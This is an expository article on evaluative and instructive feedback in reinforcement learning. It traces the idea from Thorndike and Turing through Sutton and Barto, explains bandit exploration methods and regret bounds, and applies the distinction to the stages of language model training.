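# Evaluative and instructive feedback, and why learning from evaluation requires exploration

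## Being graded and being told the answer

A person or a program can learn to act better from evaluative or instructive feedback. Evaluative feedback is a score for the action the learner took, such as a teacher's "6 out of 10" on an essay. It doesn't show whether another action would have been better. Instructive feedback is a statement of the correct action and is the same whatever the learner did, as when a teacher hands out a model essay. The distinction is part of the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives scores and adjusts. It now matters a lot in practice too, because developers train language models (the programs behind chatbots) partly on texts to imitate and partly on scores for text the models wrote.

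A learner that receives only scores must sometimes try actions other than the one it currently estimates to be best, because a score gives no direct information about the actions it did not take. These trials reduce its reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, likewise states that training a language model on scores alone "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes".

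### Actions, policies and rewards

Most of the vocabulary comes from the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (1998). An action is one of the options the learner chooses among, such as a chess move or the next word of a sentence. The policy is the rule by which it chooses. The rule may involve chance, so it is usually written as a set of probabilities, such as 70% for one action and 30% for another. The reward is the number that serves as the score. Sutton and Barto insist that the learner cannot change the rule that turns outcomes into rewards. It can change only its own policy, and learning means changing that policy to get more reward.

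Sutton and Barto explain the difference between grading and telling in a setting where the learner faces the same situation repeatedly and gets feedback immediately. In chess and many other problems, an action also changes the situation in which the next one is taken, so the reward for a good move may arrive much later. That delay creates further difficulties, but the simpler setting is enough to show the full difference between grading and telling.

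Suppose there are 100 possible actions and the learner picks number 32. Evaluative feedback would be a score for number 32, say 7.2. Instructive feedback would be the number of the correct action, say 67.

With the instruction in hand the learner can act immediately. If its policy gave every action a probability of 1%, it can move probability towards number 67 and away from the other 99. The score is harder to use. If most of the other actions would have earned about 3, then number 32 is an excellent choice and the learner should stick with it; if number 67 would have earned 9.5, number 32 is a mediocre one. Nothing in the figure 7.2 settles which of these is the case. As Sutton and Barto put it, the learner has to compare a score with the scores of other actions before it can infer anything about what to choose, whereas it can use a single instruction as it stands. They add that instruction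 is the more informative of the two even when it is noisy. (Presumably they mean moderately noisy. An instruction that named actions at random would be worth nothing.)

### A test for telling them apart

Sutton and Barto write that, in their pure forms, evaluative feedback depends entirely on the action taken and instructive feedback does not depend on it at all. We can therefore tell the two apart by changing the action in the same situation and seeing whether the feedback changes. If the learner had picked number 33, the score might have been 4.1 instead of 7.2, but the message naming number 67 would have been the same.

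Because an instruction doesn't depend on what the learner does, it can be written down before the learner acts. Sutton and Barto remark in passing that instructive "feedback" is therefore not really feedback. A collection of correct answers can also be reused to teach different learners. Scores are harder to reuse, since each applies to a particular action and a new learner may do something that nobody has scored.

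Whether feedback is evaluative or instructive depends on what reaches the learner, not on what the person giving it knows. An examiner who has the answer key but marks each answer only "right" or "wrong" is giving evaluative feedback. Barto and Dietterich point out in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning* that anyone who has the correct answers can turn them into rewards, by giving more reward the closer the learner comes, but that there is in general no way to recover the correct answers from the rewards. They could not see why anyone would want to turn answers into rewards, because it makes the learning problem harder. Developers of language models now routinely do something very similar, for reasons explained below.

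A grade amounts to an instruction in one small case. If the learner has only two actions, one of which always succeeds while the other always fails, the learner can infer from a failure that the other action was correct. This inference is unreliable when success depends on chance. In Sutton and Barto's example, two actions succeed 80% and 90% of the time. The worse one still succeeds on most tries, so a learner that treats each success as proof of correctness can easily settle on it permanently. The first edition of their book, *Reinforcement Learning*, also mentions "interesting intermediate cases" in which evaluation and instruction blend. The second edition (2018) repeats the rest of the passage almost word for word but omits that sentence.

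Instruction is much more informative than scores, and people settle for scores mostly because nobody can supply the instruction. Barto and Dietterich contrast tasks where people can supply it with tasks where they can't. People can give thousands of correct answers for handwriting samples, even though they can't explain how they read them. Very few people can say what the right move is in a master-level chess game, or how best to run a national power grid, but they can tell afterwards how well an attempt went. Barto and Dietterich give the example of someone walking around with a mobile phone, looking for a better signal. The indicator shows how good the signal is where the person is standing but not which direction would improve it, so the person has to keep walking.

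### The bandit problem

The simplest setting with purely evaluative feedback is the bandit problem. The learner repeatedly chooses among several actions whose average rewards it does not know. Each choice brings a reward that varies randomly around that action's average, and the learner sees only the reward of the action it chose. It tries to get the largest total reward over a number of choices, such as 1,000. The problem is named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", but the machine here has several levers.

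Sutton and Barto also describe the problem as that of a doctor who treats a series of seriously ill patients and must pick one of several experimental treatments for each. Suppose 6 of the 10 patients on treatment A have recovered, and 1 of the 2 on treatment B. Giving the next patient treatment A is exploitation, which means choosing the action that looks best on present estimates. Giving treatment B is exploration, which means choosing an action that does not look best now in order to learn how good it is. Two patients are very little evidence, and B may well be the better treatment. The doctor will learn only how the next patient fares on the treatment given, not how the same patient would have fared on the other. If a colleague who knew the right treatment named it, that would be instructive feedback, and the doctor would not need to explore.

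### A language model as a policy

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, the software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The user's text is the prompt, and the text the model produces is the response. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities its tokens had when they were drawn. For example, a response of three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 36%.

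A language model is already a policy, a set of probabilities over things to do next. Each token can count as an action, but when the finished text receives a single score, it is simpler to count the whole response as one action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) connects this treatment with the bandit problem. There are then far more possible actions than the 100 in the textbook example. The larger models in the open family described in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, which makes about 10^54 possible responses of just ten tokens.

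Suppose a model responds "1,240" to the prompt "How many minutes are there in a day?" A developer can train it in either of two ways.

In instructive feedback, we supply a text, such as "24 × 60 = 1,440", and adjust the model to make each token in the text more probable given the tokens before it. This adjustment doesn't depend on the model's own answer, if it gave one.

In the evaluative version, a small program compares "1,240" with the stored answer and returns a score of 0. At most, training can use that score to make "1,240" less likely, because a 0 doesn't show whether the correct answer is 1,440, 1,340 or 86,400. The score depends on what the model wrote, since "1,440" would have scored 1, whereas the text in the instructive version would have been the same for either answer.

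Here the developer already had the right answer and reduced it to a single number, the conversion that puzzled Barto and Dietterich. One reason to do this is that the answer key for a hard mathematics problem often holds only the final result, whereas the developer wants a response with pages of working that nobody has written down. Scoring the final result lets the model reach it by any method it can find.

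The same contrast shows in the formulas. When a model learns to reproduce text, the training procedure adjusts it, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) sets out, to

maximise the average, over texts *x* from a fixed collection, of Σₜ log P(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

where *x*ₜ is the token at position *t* and P is the probability that the model gave it after seeing the earlier ones. If training doubles the model's probability for one token of the collection, from 0.1 to 0.2 for example, that token's term in the sum rises by log 2, or about 0.69. Reinforcement learning has a different aim, which *Controllable AI* (2026) gives as follows:

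maximise the average, over responses *x* that the model itself samples, of R(*x*),

where R(*x*) is the reward. The thing to look at is where *x* comes from. In the first formula it comes from a collection that stays put while the model changes. In the second it comes from the model, so every change to the model also changes which responses will receive scores next.

### The stages of training

Developers build a language model in stages, and the test sorts them without much trouble.

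Pretraining, by far the largest stage, is instructive. The model learns to predict each next token of existing text, and the "correct action" is the token that the text contains. Researchers usually call this self-supervised learning because no teacher has to label anything. The feedback counts as instructive because the text is the same whatever the model predicts. The text doesn't have to be accurate, so a web page with a wrong date instructs the model to produce the wrong date. It doesn't need a human author either. The K2 Team pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens, of which about 10 trillion were synthetic (generated by software), and then continued with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material.

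Supervised fine-tuning is also instructive. Developers collect prompts and good responses, then train the model to reproduce the responses, using the same kind of objective as before. According to *Controllable AI*, this stage mostly draws out and formats abilities the model already has from pretraining.

Reinforcement learning is the evaluative stage. The model samples responses, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from human judgement, usually through a second model that has learned to predict which responses people prefer. Human preferences are still evaluative, although picking the better of two responses resembles pointing at an answer. As Lambert describes it, the model learns what a better response looks like but gets no specific response to copy. The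 person has ranked two responses that the model wrote, and a third that it did not write might be better than both.

The order of the stages varies. *Controllable AI* gives the usual textbook sequence, with reinforcement learning last. The K2 Team reversed this order for its largest model. Starting from the pretrained model, the team used reinforcement learning to train five specialists for tasks including search and tool use. Each acted in an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user, and a verifier scored the outcome. The team merged the five into one model, then used supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations to fix remaining weaknesses, such as trouble with unfamiliar software formats. The reinforcement learning took 4.7 days and the fine-tuning 8.6, so even in the late phase of training, the model spent more time learning from instructive feedback than from evaluative feedback.

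Some feedback is both evaluative and instructive. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user telling a model "you should have checked the file first". The user is telling the model both that its last step was a mistake and what it should have done instead.

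## How the two kinds of feedback came to be told apart, 1911 to 1998

Psychologists wrote about learning by trial and error in the nineteenth century, and in 1911 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike stated it as a principle he called the law of effect. According to this law, when an animal makes several responses to the same situation, the responses followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation and more likely to recur. Discomfort weakens the connection, and stronger satisfaction or discomfort changes it more.

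Thorndike was describing evaluative feedback. A cat that escapes from a cage by pressing a lever finds food outside, but nobody has shown it the lever. The cat must first press it by accident or for some other reason, because satisfaction can strengthen only a response that has occurred. Thorndike assumed that animals try several things.

### Turing's tentative entries

In 1948 Alan Turing sketched a machine that would learn in much the same way, through what he called a "pleasure-pain system". The machine has a table of what to do in each configuration, much of it blank at first. When the machine reaches a configuration whose entry is blank, it fills the entry in at random and acts on it. These entries stay tentative until a pain signal cancels them all or a pleasure signal makes them all permanent.

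Both rules are crude. Suppose the machine has filled in five blanks since the last signal, and four of the choices were good. If a pain signal follows, the machine erases all five entries, including the four good ones. A pleasure signal makes the entries permanent, so the machine stops exploring alternatives to them. It will keep a tolerable choice forever, even if another would have been much better.

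Turing tried the procedure with pencil and paper, found it too laborious, and hoped that someone would run it on an electronic computer. According to Rouly's *Artificial Intelligence Using P-Type Unorganised Machines*, more than half a century passed before anyone reported doing so. Rouly's version controlled 255 simulated mice that had to find food in an enclosure by smell. Most failed to learn to survive, but three survived so long that Rouly had to stop them. Their tables showed that they had learned to stay near the food and not to explore.

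### Errors mistaken for rewards

In 1954 Farley and Clark described a simulated neural network that learned by trial and error. By 1955 they had moved to pattern recognition, where a network learns from examples with known answers and has to generalise to new ones. In their history of the field, Sutton and Barto see this as the start of a long confusion, in which many researchers believed they were studying learning from rewards when their systems were learning from correct answers. For example, Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, and Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff, who developed a similar device, all wrote about rewards and punishments.

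A perceptron's error signal is easy to mistake for evaluative feedback. A perceptron is a simple network that sorts patterns into two classes, 0 and 1. After each answer it receives an error of 0 if the answer was correct, +1 if it answered 0 and should have answered 1, and −1 if it answered 1 and should have answered 0. This signal looks like a grade, and it seems to pass the test of whether the feedback changes when the action changes. When the correct class is 1, answering 0 brings an error of +1 and answering 1 brings an error of 0.

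But if we add the error to the perceptron's output, we get 0 + 1 = 1 in one case and 1 + 0 = 1 in the other. The sum is always the correct class, so the error signal is another way of stating the correct answer. An essay's score of 7.2 is different, because we can't add anything to it to get a better essay.

Barto and Sutton (1981), in *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence*, made the point by asking where the learner ends and its environment begins. Training a perceptron requires subtracting its answer from the correct class. If we count that subtraction as part of the environment, the perceptron appears to act and then be evaluated. If we count it as part of the perceptron, the perceptron receives patterns together with their classes. Moving the subtraction requires no extra information, so the two descriptions are equivalent, and the second makes clear that the perceptron has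 no influence on the information it receives.

Partly because of this confusion, research on genuine trial-and-error learning became rare in the 1960s and 1970s. Barto and Sutton found a widespread belief that researchers had already built the law of effect into learning machines and gained little from it, but they themselves thought the idea had hardly been tried.

### Two ways to balance a pole

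Two attempts at the same control problem show the difference between evaluative and instructive feedback. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart, and the controller has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right.

Widrow and Smith (1964) used instruction to train a controller to balance a pole. Their teacher could already balance it, and they used the teacher's push in each state as the correct output for that state, so the controller did not need to try pushes of its own. Widrow described the general principle that once we represent the state of a system as a pattern, learning to control the system is the same as learning to classify patterns.

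Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers (1968) built a system that learned without a teacher. Michie had earlier built a noughts-and-crosses player out of matchboxes, one for each position, with a different colour of bead for each possible move. Someone chose each move by drawing a bead at random from the matching box, and after the game added or removed beads of the colours drawn, depending on the result. If a box held two beads for each of three moves, each move had a probability of one third. Adding one bead for a winning move would raise its probability to 3/7, or about 43%. The other moves would still be drawn fairly often, so the random draw provided exploration.

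Michie and Chambers called their pole-balancing system BOXES. Its only evaluation was a failure signal, which it received when the pole fell or the cart ran off the end of the track. According to Barto and Sutton, the system measured the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle and the rate at which the angle was changing, all at regular intervals. It divided position into three ranges, velocity into three, angle into six and the angle's rate of change into three, giving 3 × 3 × 6 × 3 = 162 situations, or "boxes". For each box it stored two estimates of the time until failure, one for pushing left and one for pushing right.

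When the system entered a box, it chose the push with the higher estimate and started counting steps. When failure came, it used the count to revise the estimate for that push. Suppose the estimates in some box are 50 steps for left and 40 for right. The system pushes left, and the pole falls 10 steps later. If it averages the old estimate with the new count, the estimate for left drops to 30, and the next time it enters that box it will push right.

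Michie and Chambers reported that this worked on a nontrivial task. The system didn't need anyone who could balance a pole, but it had to drop the pole many times. A fall also didn't show which of the many pushes before it had caused it. As Barto and Sutton describe the procedure, nothing makes the system test the push with the lower estimate, so if bad luck gave a good push a low estimate early on, the system would return to it only after the estimate for the other push had fallen even lower.

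### Learning with a critic

A few years later, Widrow also tried learning without correct answers. In *Punish/Reward*, Widrow, Gupta and Maitra (1973) trained a simple adaptive device to play blackjack. The device started with no knowledge of the game or its objective, and its only feedback was whether it had won or lost. They called this "learning with a critic", as opposed to learning with a teacher. The critic only has to report the result of the game, so it does not need to know how to play.

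Their method turned each game's result into makeshift instruction. After a win, they adjusted the device as though every decision it had made in that game had been correct, and after a loss, as though the opposite of each decision had been correct. Each decision had an opposite because the player was choosing between taking another card and stopping.

Some of these made-up answers are badly wrong. If the device stops at 20 and the dealer reaches 21, the procedure trains it to take another card at 20. But stopping at 20 wins much more often than it loses, so over many games the correct answers outnumber the wrong ones. The device performed nearly as well as the best known strategy, which the mathematician Edward Thorp had worked out.

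Widrow soon returned to other work, and Harry Klopf did the most to revive trial-and-error learning in artificial intelligence. In 1972 Klopf argued that researchers had lost sight of the basic fact that animals try to get things from their surroundings. He thought that even a single nerve cell does this. In his theory, if a cell receives further excitation after firing, the excitatory connections that made it fire grow stronger, and if it receives inhibition, the inhibitory connections that were active at the time grow stronger. The law of effect would then apply to individual cells, with excitation as the reward.

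Klopf called such a component a heterostat, to contrast it with devices such as thermostats, which keep a quantity within fixed limits. A thermostat has a setting and can measure how far the room's temperature is from it. A heterostat is meant to maximize a quantity, but it has no information about how high that quantity can go or which action will maximize it.

### The distinction stated

Barto and Sutton's 1981 report came out of a US Air Force-funded study of whether Klopf's ideas were any good. It explains the difference between the two kinds of learning most clearly by comparing two searches. Someone looking for a name in a phone directory knows the name from the start and can stop on finding it. But nothing about a single adjective shows that it is the best one for a phrase. Even with a complete list of adjectives and an easy way to rate each one, a writer would have to rate them all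 to be sure.

Barto and Sutton called the search for the name an error-correction problem and the search for the adjective an extremum search. We can turn any error-correction problem into an extremum search by minimising the size of the error, but we can't generally do the reverse, because measuring an error requires knowing the target.

Barto and Sutton also saw that a teacher must already have the right answers for a large set of cases, so learning with a teacher works only on problems that somebody can largely solve already. A critic needs much less, so a learner with a critic can learn things about good actions that the critic doesn't know. But Barto and Sutton knew of no general method that worked well when the critic gave feedback only occasionally, such as at the end of a chess game.

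Over the next few years, Barto, Sutton and their colleagues built learners to show that the distinction mattered in practice. In 1983, Barto and Sutton returned to Michie and Chambers's pole-balancing task with Charles Anderson, and added a component that learned to provide evaluations between failures. Barto, Sutton and Watkins later wrote that decisions with delayed consequences are very common and that supervised methods have difficulty with them.

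By 1985, researchers had rules for finding the best action by trial and error in a single situation, and other rules for learning the correct answer to each of many patterns. That year, Barto and P. Anandan described tasks that combine the two problems, in which the learner sees many patterns but gets only reward or penalty for its response to each. Their algorithm includes rules of both older kinds as special cases, and they proved that it achieves a form of optimal performance.

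### Selection and instruction

In their 1998 textbook, Sutton and Barto brought these arguments together in a section called "Evaluation Versus Instruction", based mainly on work that Sutton first presented in 1984. They describe learning from grades as learning by selection. The learner generates actions, observes the results and keeps the actions that do best.

Learning by instruction involves no search among actions. A network may still need a long search for the internal settings that reproduce the answers it has received, and it must also generalise to situations where it has received none, which is hard. Sutton and Barto add that such a system can't really be said to learn to control its environment, because it follows the information it receives and doesn't influence that information.

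With only two actions, a failure amounts to an instruction to take the other one, as long as chance plays no part. Sutton and Barto tested what happens when a learner reasons this way even though success does depend on chance. Their "supervised algorithm" counts each success as a vote for the action taken and each failure as a vote for the other action, and it always takes the action with more votes. They ran it on two tasks:

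| | Worse action succeeds | Better action succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Task A | 10% of the time | 20% of the time |
| Task B | 80% of the time | 90% of the time |

On task A, suppose the better action is a few votes ahead, so the learner takes it. It fails four times out of five. Each failure is a vote for the worse action and each success a vote for the better one, so the lead shrinks by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 votes per try on average, until the worse action is ahead and the learner switches to it. The worse action fails nine times out of ten, so its lead shrinks faster, by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 votes per try, and the learner switches back. It keeps switching like this indefinitely. In the long run the votes lost by each action have to balance, so the learner takes the better action on four tries out of every seven, since 4 × 0.6 = 3 × 0.8. More practice does not raise that share above 57%.

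Task B produces the opposite problem. If the learner happens to start with the worse action, it succeeds four times out of five, and each success adds a vote for that action. The action's lead grows by 0.6 votes per try on average. The better action would build a lead faster, by 0.8 votes per try, but the learner isn't taking it and so gets no evidence of this. With equal votes at the start and ties broken at random, the learner settles permanently on the better action in about 59% of runs and on the worse one in about 41%.

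In Sutton and Barto's simulations, averaged over 2,000 runs, the learner chose the better action only slightly more than half the time on either task. The averages look similar, but on task A every learner keeps switching between the actions, while on task B each learner settles on one, and a large minority settle on the worse one. A learner that kept a separate success rate for each action would avoid both problems, as long as it kept trying both actions.

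The voting method works when the better action succeeds more than half the time and the worse one less than half. Many blackjack decisions are presumably like that, which would help to explain Widrow's good result. Others are more like task A. A player holding 16 against a dealer's ten will probably lose whether they hit or stand, so a loss is very weak evidence of which choice was better.

### How the learning automata did

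Sutton and Barto also tried two older rules that use the same inference but apply it more gradually. Both come from research on learning automata, which are simple devices that choose among actions by trial and error. The Soviet mathematician M. L. Tsetlin and colleagues began this research in the 1960s. The learner keeps a probability for each action instead of counting votes.

Under the linear reward-penalty rule, the learner decides after each try which action was "correct", as in the voting method, and moves that action's probability a fixed fraction of the way towards 100%. With a fraction of one tenth, a probability of 50% would rise to 55%. The rule did little or no better than voting. The probability of the better action stops drifting when it equals the share of tries on which the learner judges that action correct, which is about 53% on task A and 67% on task B.

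Linear reward-inaction is the same rule except that the learner ignores failures. It eventually did very well on task A, where failures had caused all the trouble, but it did not do well on task B, and it was slow on both. On task B, nearly every try succeeds with either action. If one action gets ahead by luck, the learner takes it more often, so it collects more successes. The learner can then almost stop trying the other action before the small difference between their success rates, 80% and 90%, has any effect.

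Tsetlin's own automaton has several levels of confidence in each action. A success moves it up a level, a failure moves it down, and a failure at the lowest level makes it switch actions. *Learning Automata*, part of a survey of reinforcement learning, states that with enough levels it comes as close as we like to the best possible performance on a problem with two actions. This is true of task B, where five levels are enough for it to take the better action about 98% of the time, but not of task A. Most tries at task A fail, so confidence in either action never builds up, and even with unlimited levels the automaton takes the better action only 57% of the time, the same as voting.

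An exercise in the 1998 book shows why instruction never causes this kind of trouble, even when it is unreliable. Suppose a teacher names one of two actions but names the wrong one 30% of the time. If success means agreeing with the teacher, the correct action succeeds 70% of the time and the wrong one 30%. The two success rates always add up to 100%, so if the teacher is right more often than not, the correct action's rate is above half, the wrong one's is below, and voting works. No such teacher could produce task A or task B, where the rates add up to 30% and 170% respectively.

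With more than two actions, a failure doesn't reveal which action was correct, even if chance plays no part. If action 32 of 100 fails, any of the other 99 might have been correct. Sutton and Barto add that it is not at all clear how to infer the correct action from a graded reward like 7.2.

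## The bandit problem and the price of trying things, 1933 to 2024

A learner that compares the average scores of its actions needs enough scores for each of them, but in a bandit problem its own choices determine which scores it gets. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, asks how an algorithm that always chooses arm 1 could find out that arm 2 is better. ("Arm" is the usual word for an action in a bandit problem.)

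A greedy learner always takes the arm with the highest average score so far, so it stops collecting scores for the other arms. If one of their averages is too low, it stays too low.

### How a greedy learner gets stuck

Suppose one arm succeeds 80% of the time and another 40%. The learner tries each once and is greedy from then on. The better arm fails on its first try with probability 0.2 and the worse one succeeds with probability 0.4, so both happen with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. In that case, the better arm's average is 0. The worse arm's average starts at 1 and will fall, but it can never reach 0 because it includes a success, so the learner never returns to the better arm. Over the next 1,000 tries, it gets about 400 successes instead of 800.

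The full risk is higher than 8%. Both arms fail at first in 12% of runs. If the learner breaks ties at random, it then sticks with whichever arm succeeds first, and in a third of these runs that is the worse one, which adds another 4%. (It can also get stuck after both arms succeed at first, but this is rarer.)

The stuck learner's estimate for the arm it keeps using approaches the true 40%, but its estimate for the other arm wrongly stays at 0, and only another try could correct it. In general, a greedy learner corrects overestimates, because it keeps trying arms that look good, but leaves underestimates uncorrected.

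Researchers measure the damage by regret, the reward lost compared with always taking the best arm. If μ(*a*) is the average reward of arm *a*, μ\* is the highest of these averages and *a*ₜ is the arm chosen on try *t*, the regret after *T* tries is

R(*T*) = μ\**T* − Σₜ μ(*a*ₜ).

A stuck learner's regret grows by 0.4 with every try. Since at least 12% of greedy learners get stuck in this example, the average regret over all runs is at least 48 after 1,000 tries, and it grows in proportion to the number of tries. A method counts as successful if its regret grows more slowly than the number of tries, so that the average regret per try shrinks towards zero.

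The simplest solution is to try every arm a fixed number of times before settling on one. With 10 tries of each arm, the learner loses 4 successes while exploring and then has about a 3% chance of settling on the worse arm for the other 980 tries. Its regret over 1,000 tries is about 15 on average. With 100 tries of each, it will almost certainly settle on the right arm, but it loses 40 successes while exploring. The best number depends on the difference between the arms, which the learner doesn't know. Slivkins shows that without this knowledge, exploring first can keep regret over *T* tries to roughly *T*^(2/3) in the worst case, whereas methods that adjust their exploration to the results so far can keep it to roughly √*T*. For 10,000 tries these are about 464 and 100, leaving out constants and logarithms.

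### Four ways to explore

William Thompson proposed the oldest method in 1933, for choosing between treatments in clinical trials. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes how it works for arms that either succeed or fail. The learner starts by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely for every arm. After *s* successes and *f* failures on an arm, the probability density of a rate *x* is proportional to *x*^*s*(1 − *x*)^*f*. Before each choice, the learner draws one rate at random from each arm's distribution, then takes the arm with the highest draw. It therefore chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best, given the evidence so far.

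If the doctor has seen 6 of 10 patients recover on treatment A and 1 of 2 on treatment B, Thompson sampling, as the method is now called, gives the next patient B with probability 5/13, or about 38%. In the two-arm example, after the better arm has failed once and the worse one has succeeded once, Thompson sampling goes back to the better arm with probability 1/6. If it keeps choosing the worse arm instead, and that arm's success rate turns out to be close to 40%, the probability of going back rises towards 36%, because a single failure is weak evidence that the better arm's rate is below 40%.

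Thompson sampling is popular partly because it is easy to build prior knowledge into it. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) applies it to problems such as product assortment and recommendation. The theory took much longer to develop, and according to Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, it was only in 2012 that Agrawal and Goyal first proved that the method's regret grows only logarithmically.

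The second method is epsilon-greedy. With probability 1 − ε the learner takes the arm with the highest average, and with probability ε it takes an arm at random. If ε is 0.1 and there are two arms, a stuck learner tries the neglected arm 5% of the time, so it goes back after 20 tries on average. But it never stops exploring, so even after it has identified the better arm, it takes the worse one on 5% of tries and loses an average of 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 successes per try.

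We can fix this by shrinking ε over time. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer proved in 2002 that regret grows only logarithmically if ε on try *t* is *K*/(*d*²*t*), where *K* is the number of arms and *d* is smaller than the gap between the best and second-best arms. They also found that performance falls off quickly unless *d* is close to that gap. So, like exploring first, this version requires knowing the size of the gap, which we don't know in advance.

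A third method is to start every estimate far too high and then choose greedily. Whichever arm the learner takes, the reward is disappointing, the estimate falls, and another arm looks better. This works because greedy choice corrects overestimates. The learner should move its estimate *Q* only part of the way towards each reward *R*, by the rule

*Q* ← *Q* + α(*R* − *Q*).

With α = 0.1 and a starting estimate of 5, an arm with an average reward of 0 still has an estimate of about 1.6 after 11 tries. If the learner used plain averages instead, the first reward would replace the starting estimate, and high starting values would guarantee each arm only one try. High starting values encourage exploration only at the start, so they don't help if the rewards change later.

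The fourth method, upper confidence bounds, keeps the optimism going. On try *t* the learner takes the arm with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *c*√(ln *t* / *N*(*a*)),

where *Q*(*a*) is the arm's average reward so far, *N*(*a*) is the number of times the learner has tried it, and *c* sets how much to explore. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks each time the learner tries the arm and grows slowly while the learner tries others. An arm can have a high total because it has paid well or because the learner has hardly tried it, and as Slivkins points out, either is a good reason to choose it.

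With *c* = √2, the method recovers quickly from the unlucky start. On the third try, the better arm's total is 0 + 1.48 and the worse arm's is 1 + 1.48, so the learner takes the worse arm. By the fifth try, the better arm's total has risen to 1.79, while the worse arm's bonus has dropped to 1.04. The learner then returns to the better arm, unless the worse arm has succeeded every time, in which case it returns on the seventh try.

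The form of the bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability. The average of *N* rewards between 0 and 1 lies within √(2 ln *T* / *N*) of the true average with probability at least 1 − 2/*T*⁴. With 1,000 tries planned (*T* = 1,000), the chance that the true average is outside this range is at most two in a trillion.

### The ten-armed test

Sutton and Barto compared all of these methods except Thompson sampling on 2,000 randomly generated problems with ten arms each. They drew each arm's true average from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each reward was the arm's true average plus random noise, also with variance 1. Each learner had 1,000 steps per problem.

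The greedy learner improved slightly faster than the others at first, then levelled off at a reward of about 1 per step, when the best possible was about 1.55. It found the best arm in only about a third of the problems. Sutton and Barto explain that in the other two thirds, its first samples of the best arm were disappointing and it never went back. In some of those problems, it may never have tried the best arm, because every estimate started at 0 and it could settle on the first arm that seemed to give a reward above 0.

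Epsilon-greedy did better in the long run. With ε = 0.1 it usually found the best arm early, but it could never take that arm more than 91% of the time, because it chose greedily 90% of the time and only a tenth of its random choices landed on the best arm. With ε = 0.01 it improved more slowly, but its limit was 99.1%, so it would eventually have overtaken the ε = 0.1 version.

In a separate comparison, a greedy learner whose estimates all started at 5 did worse than epsilon-greedy at first because it explored more, but it did better later. Upper confidence bounds with *c* = 2 generally beat epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1, except during the first ten steps, when the learner tried each arm once.

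Sutton and Barto note that exploration would matter more than it did in this test if the rewards were noisier. If the rewards had no noise, one try would reveal an arm's true value, and the greedy method might do best. They also warn that upper confidence bounds are hard to extend beyond bandits to problems with many situations, where epsilon-greedy still works.

### How much exploration is unavoidable

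In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved that any method that stops trying inferior arms altogether must do badly on some problems. Their theorem covers every method for which the number of inferior choices in *n* tries grows more slowly than any positive power of *n*, whatever the arms' true averages are. Without this condition, "always take arm 1" would count as a perfect method whenever arm 1 was the best. According to *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Lai and Robbins introduced upper confidence bounds in the same paper.

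For arms that succeed or fail, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi state the bound as

lim inf R(*n*) / ln *n* ≥ Σ Δᵢ / kl(μᵢ, μ\*), as *n* goes to infinity.

The sum runs over the inferior arms, and Δᵢ = μ\* − μᵢ is the amount lost each time the learner takes arm *i*. The other quantity,

kl(*p*, *q*) = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)),

measures how easily we can tell the results of an arm with success rate *p* from those of an arm with rate *q*. In words, the learner has to try each inferior arm at least about ln *n* / kl(μᵢ, μ\*) times.

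With success rates of 40% and 80%, kl is 0.38. The learner must try the worse arm about 18 times in 1,000 tries and about 36 times in a million. With rates of 80% and 90%, as in Sutton and Barto's task B, kl is only 0.044, and the figures are about 156 and 311. (The bound is exact only in the limit, so these are rough guides.)

To see where the logarithm comes from, suppose the learner has tried the 40% arm *m* times. An arm with a rate just above 80% could have produced the same results through bad luck, with probability roughly e^(−0.38*m*). If the arm is actually that good and the learner abandons it, the learner loses something on nearly every remaining try, so the expected loss is proportional to *n* × e^(−0.38*m*). To stop this loss from growing with *n*, the learner needs *m* to be about ln *n* / 0.38. The learner loses more from a permanent mistake when *n* is larger, which justifies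 a few more tries to make that mistake less likely.

The regret of upper confidence bound algorithms also grows in proportion to ln *n*, and a refined version, KL-UCB, attains the Lai–Robbins bound for arms whose only outcomes are success and failure.

This growth would not occur if the learner saw both arms' results after each choice. It could then take the arm with more successes so far. If the arms' results are independent and the learner breaks ties at random, it will choose the worse arm 1.75 times on average, mostly near the start, however long it continues, and its total regret will be 0.7 successes. When it sees only the chosen arm's result, the Lai–Robbins figure for regret is about 7 successes for 1,000 tries and 14 for a million.

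### What the missing scores cost

Slivkins distinguishes problems by what the learner sees besides the reward it gets. A news website that shows a reader one headline gets bandit feedback, because it learns whether the reader clicks on that headline but nothing about the others. An investor who buys one stock gets full feedback, because they can look up how every other stock did that day. A shop that sells an app for $5 gets something in between. When a customer buys, the shop learns that they would also have bought at $4, but not whether they would have paid $6.

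If every action is either right or wrong, an instruction provides full feedback. When a teacher names action 67 of 100 as the correct one, the learner can infer that it would have scored 1 and the other 99 would have scored 0. We can therefore use the theory of full feedback to measure how much a learner loses by receiving evaluations instead of instructions.

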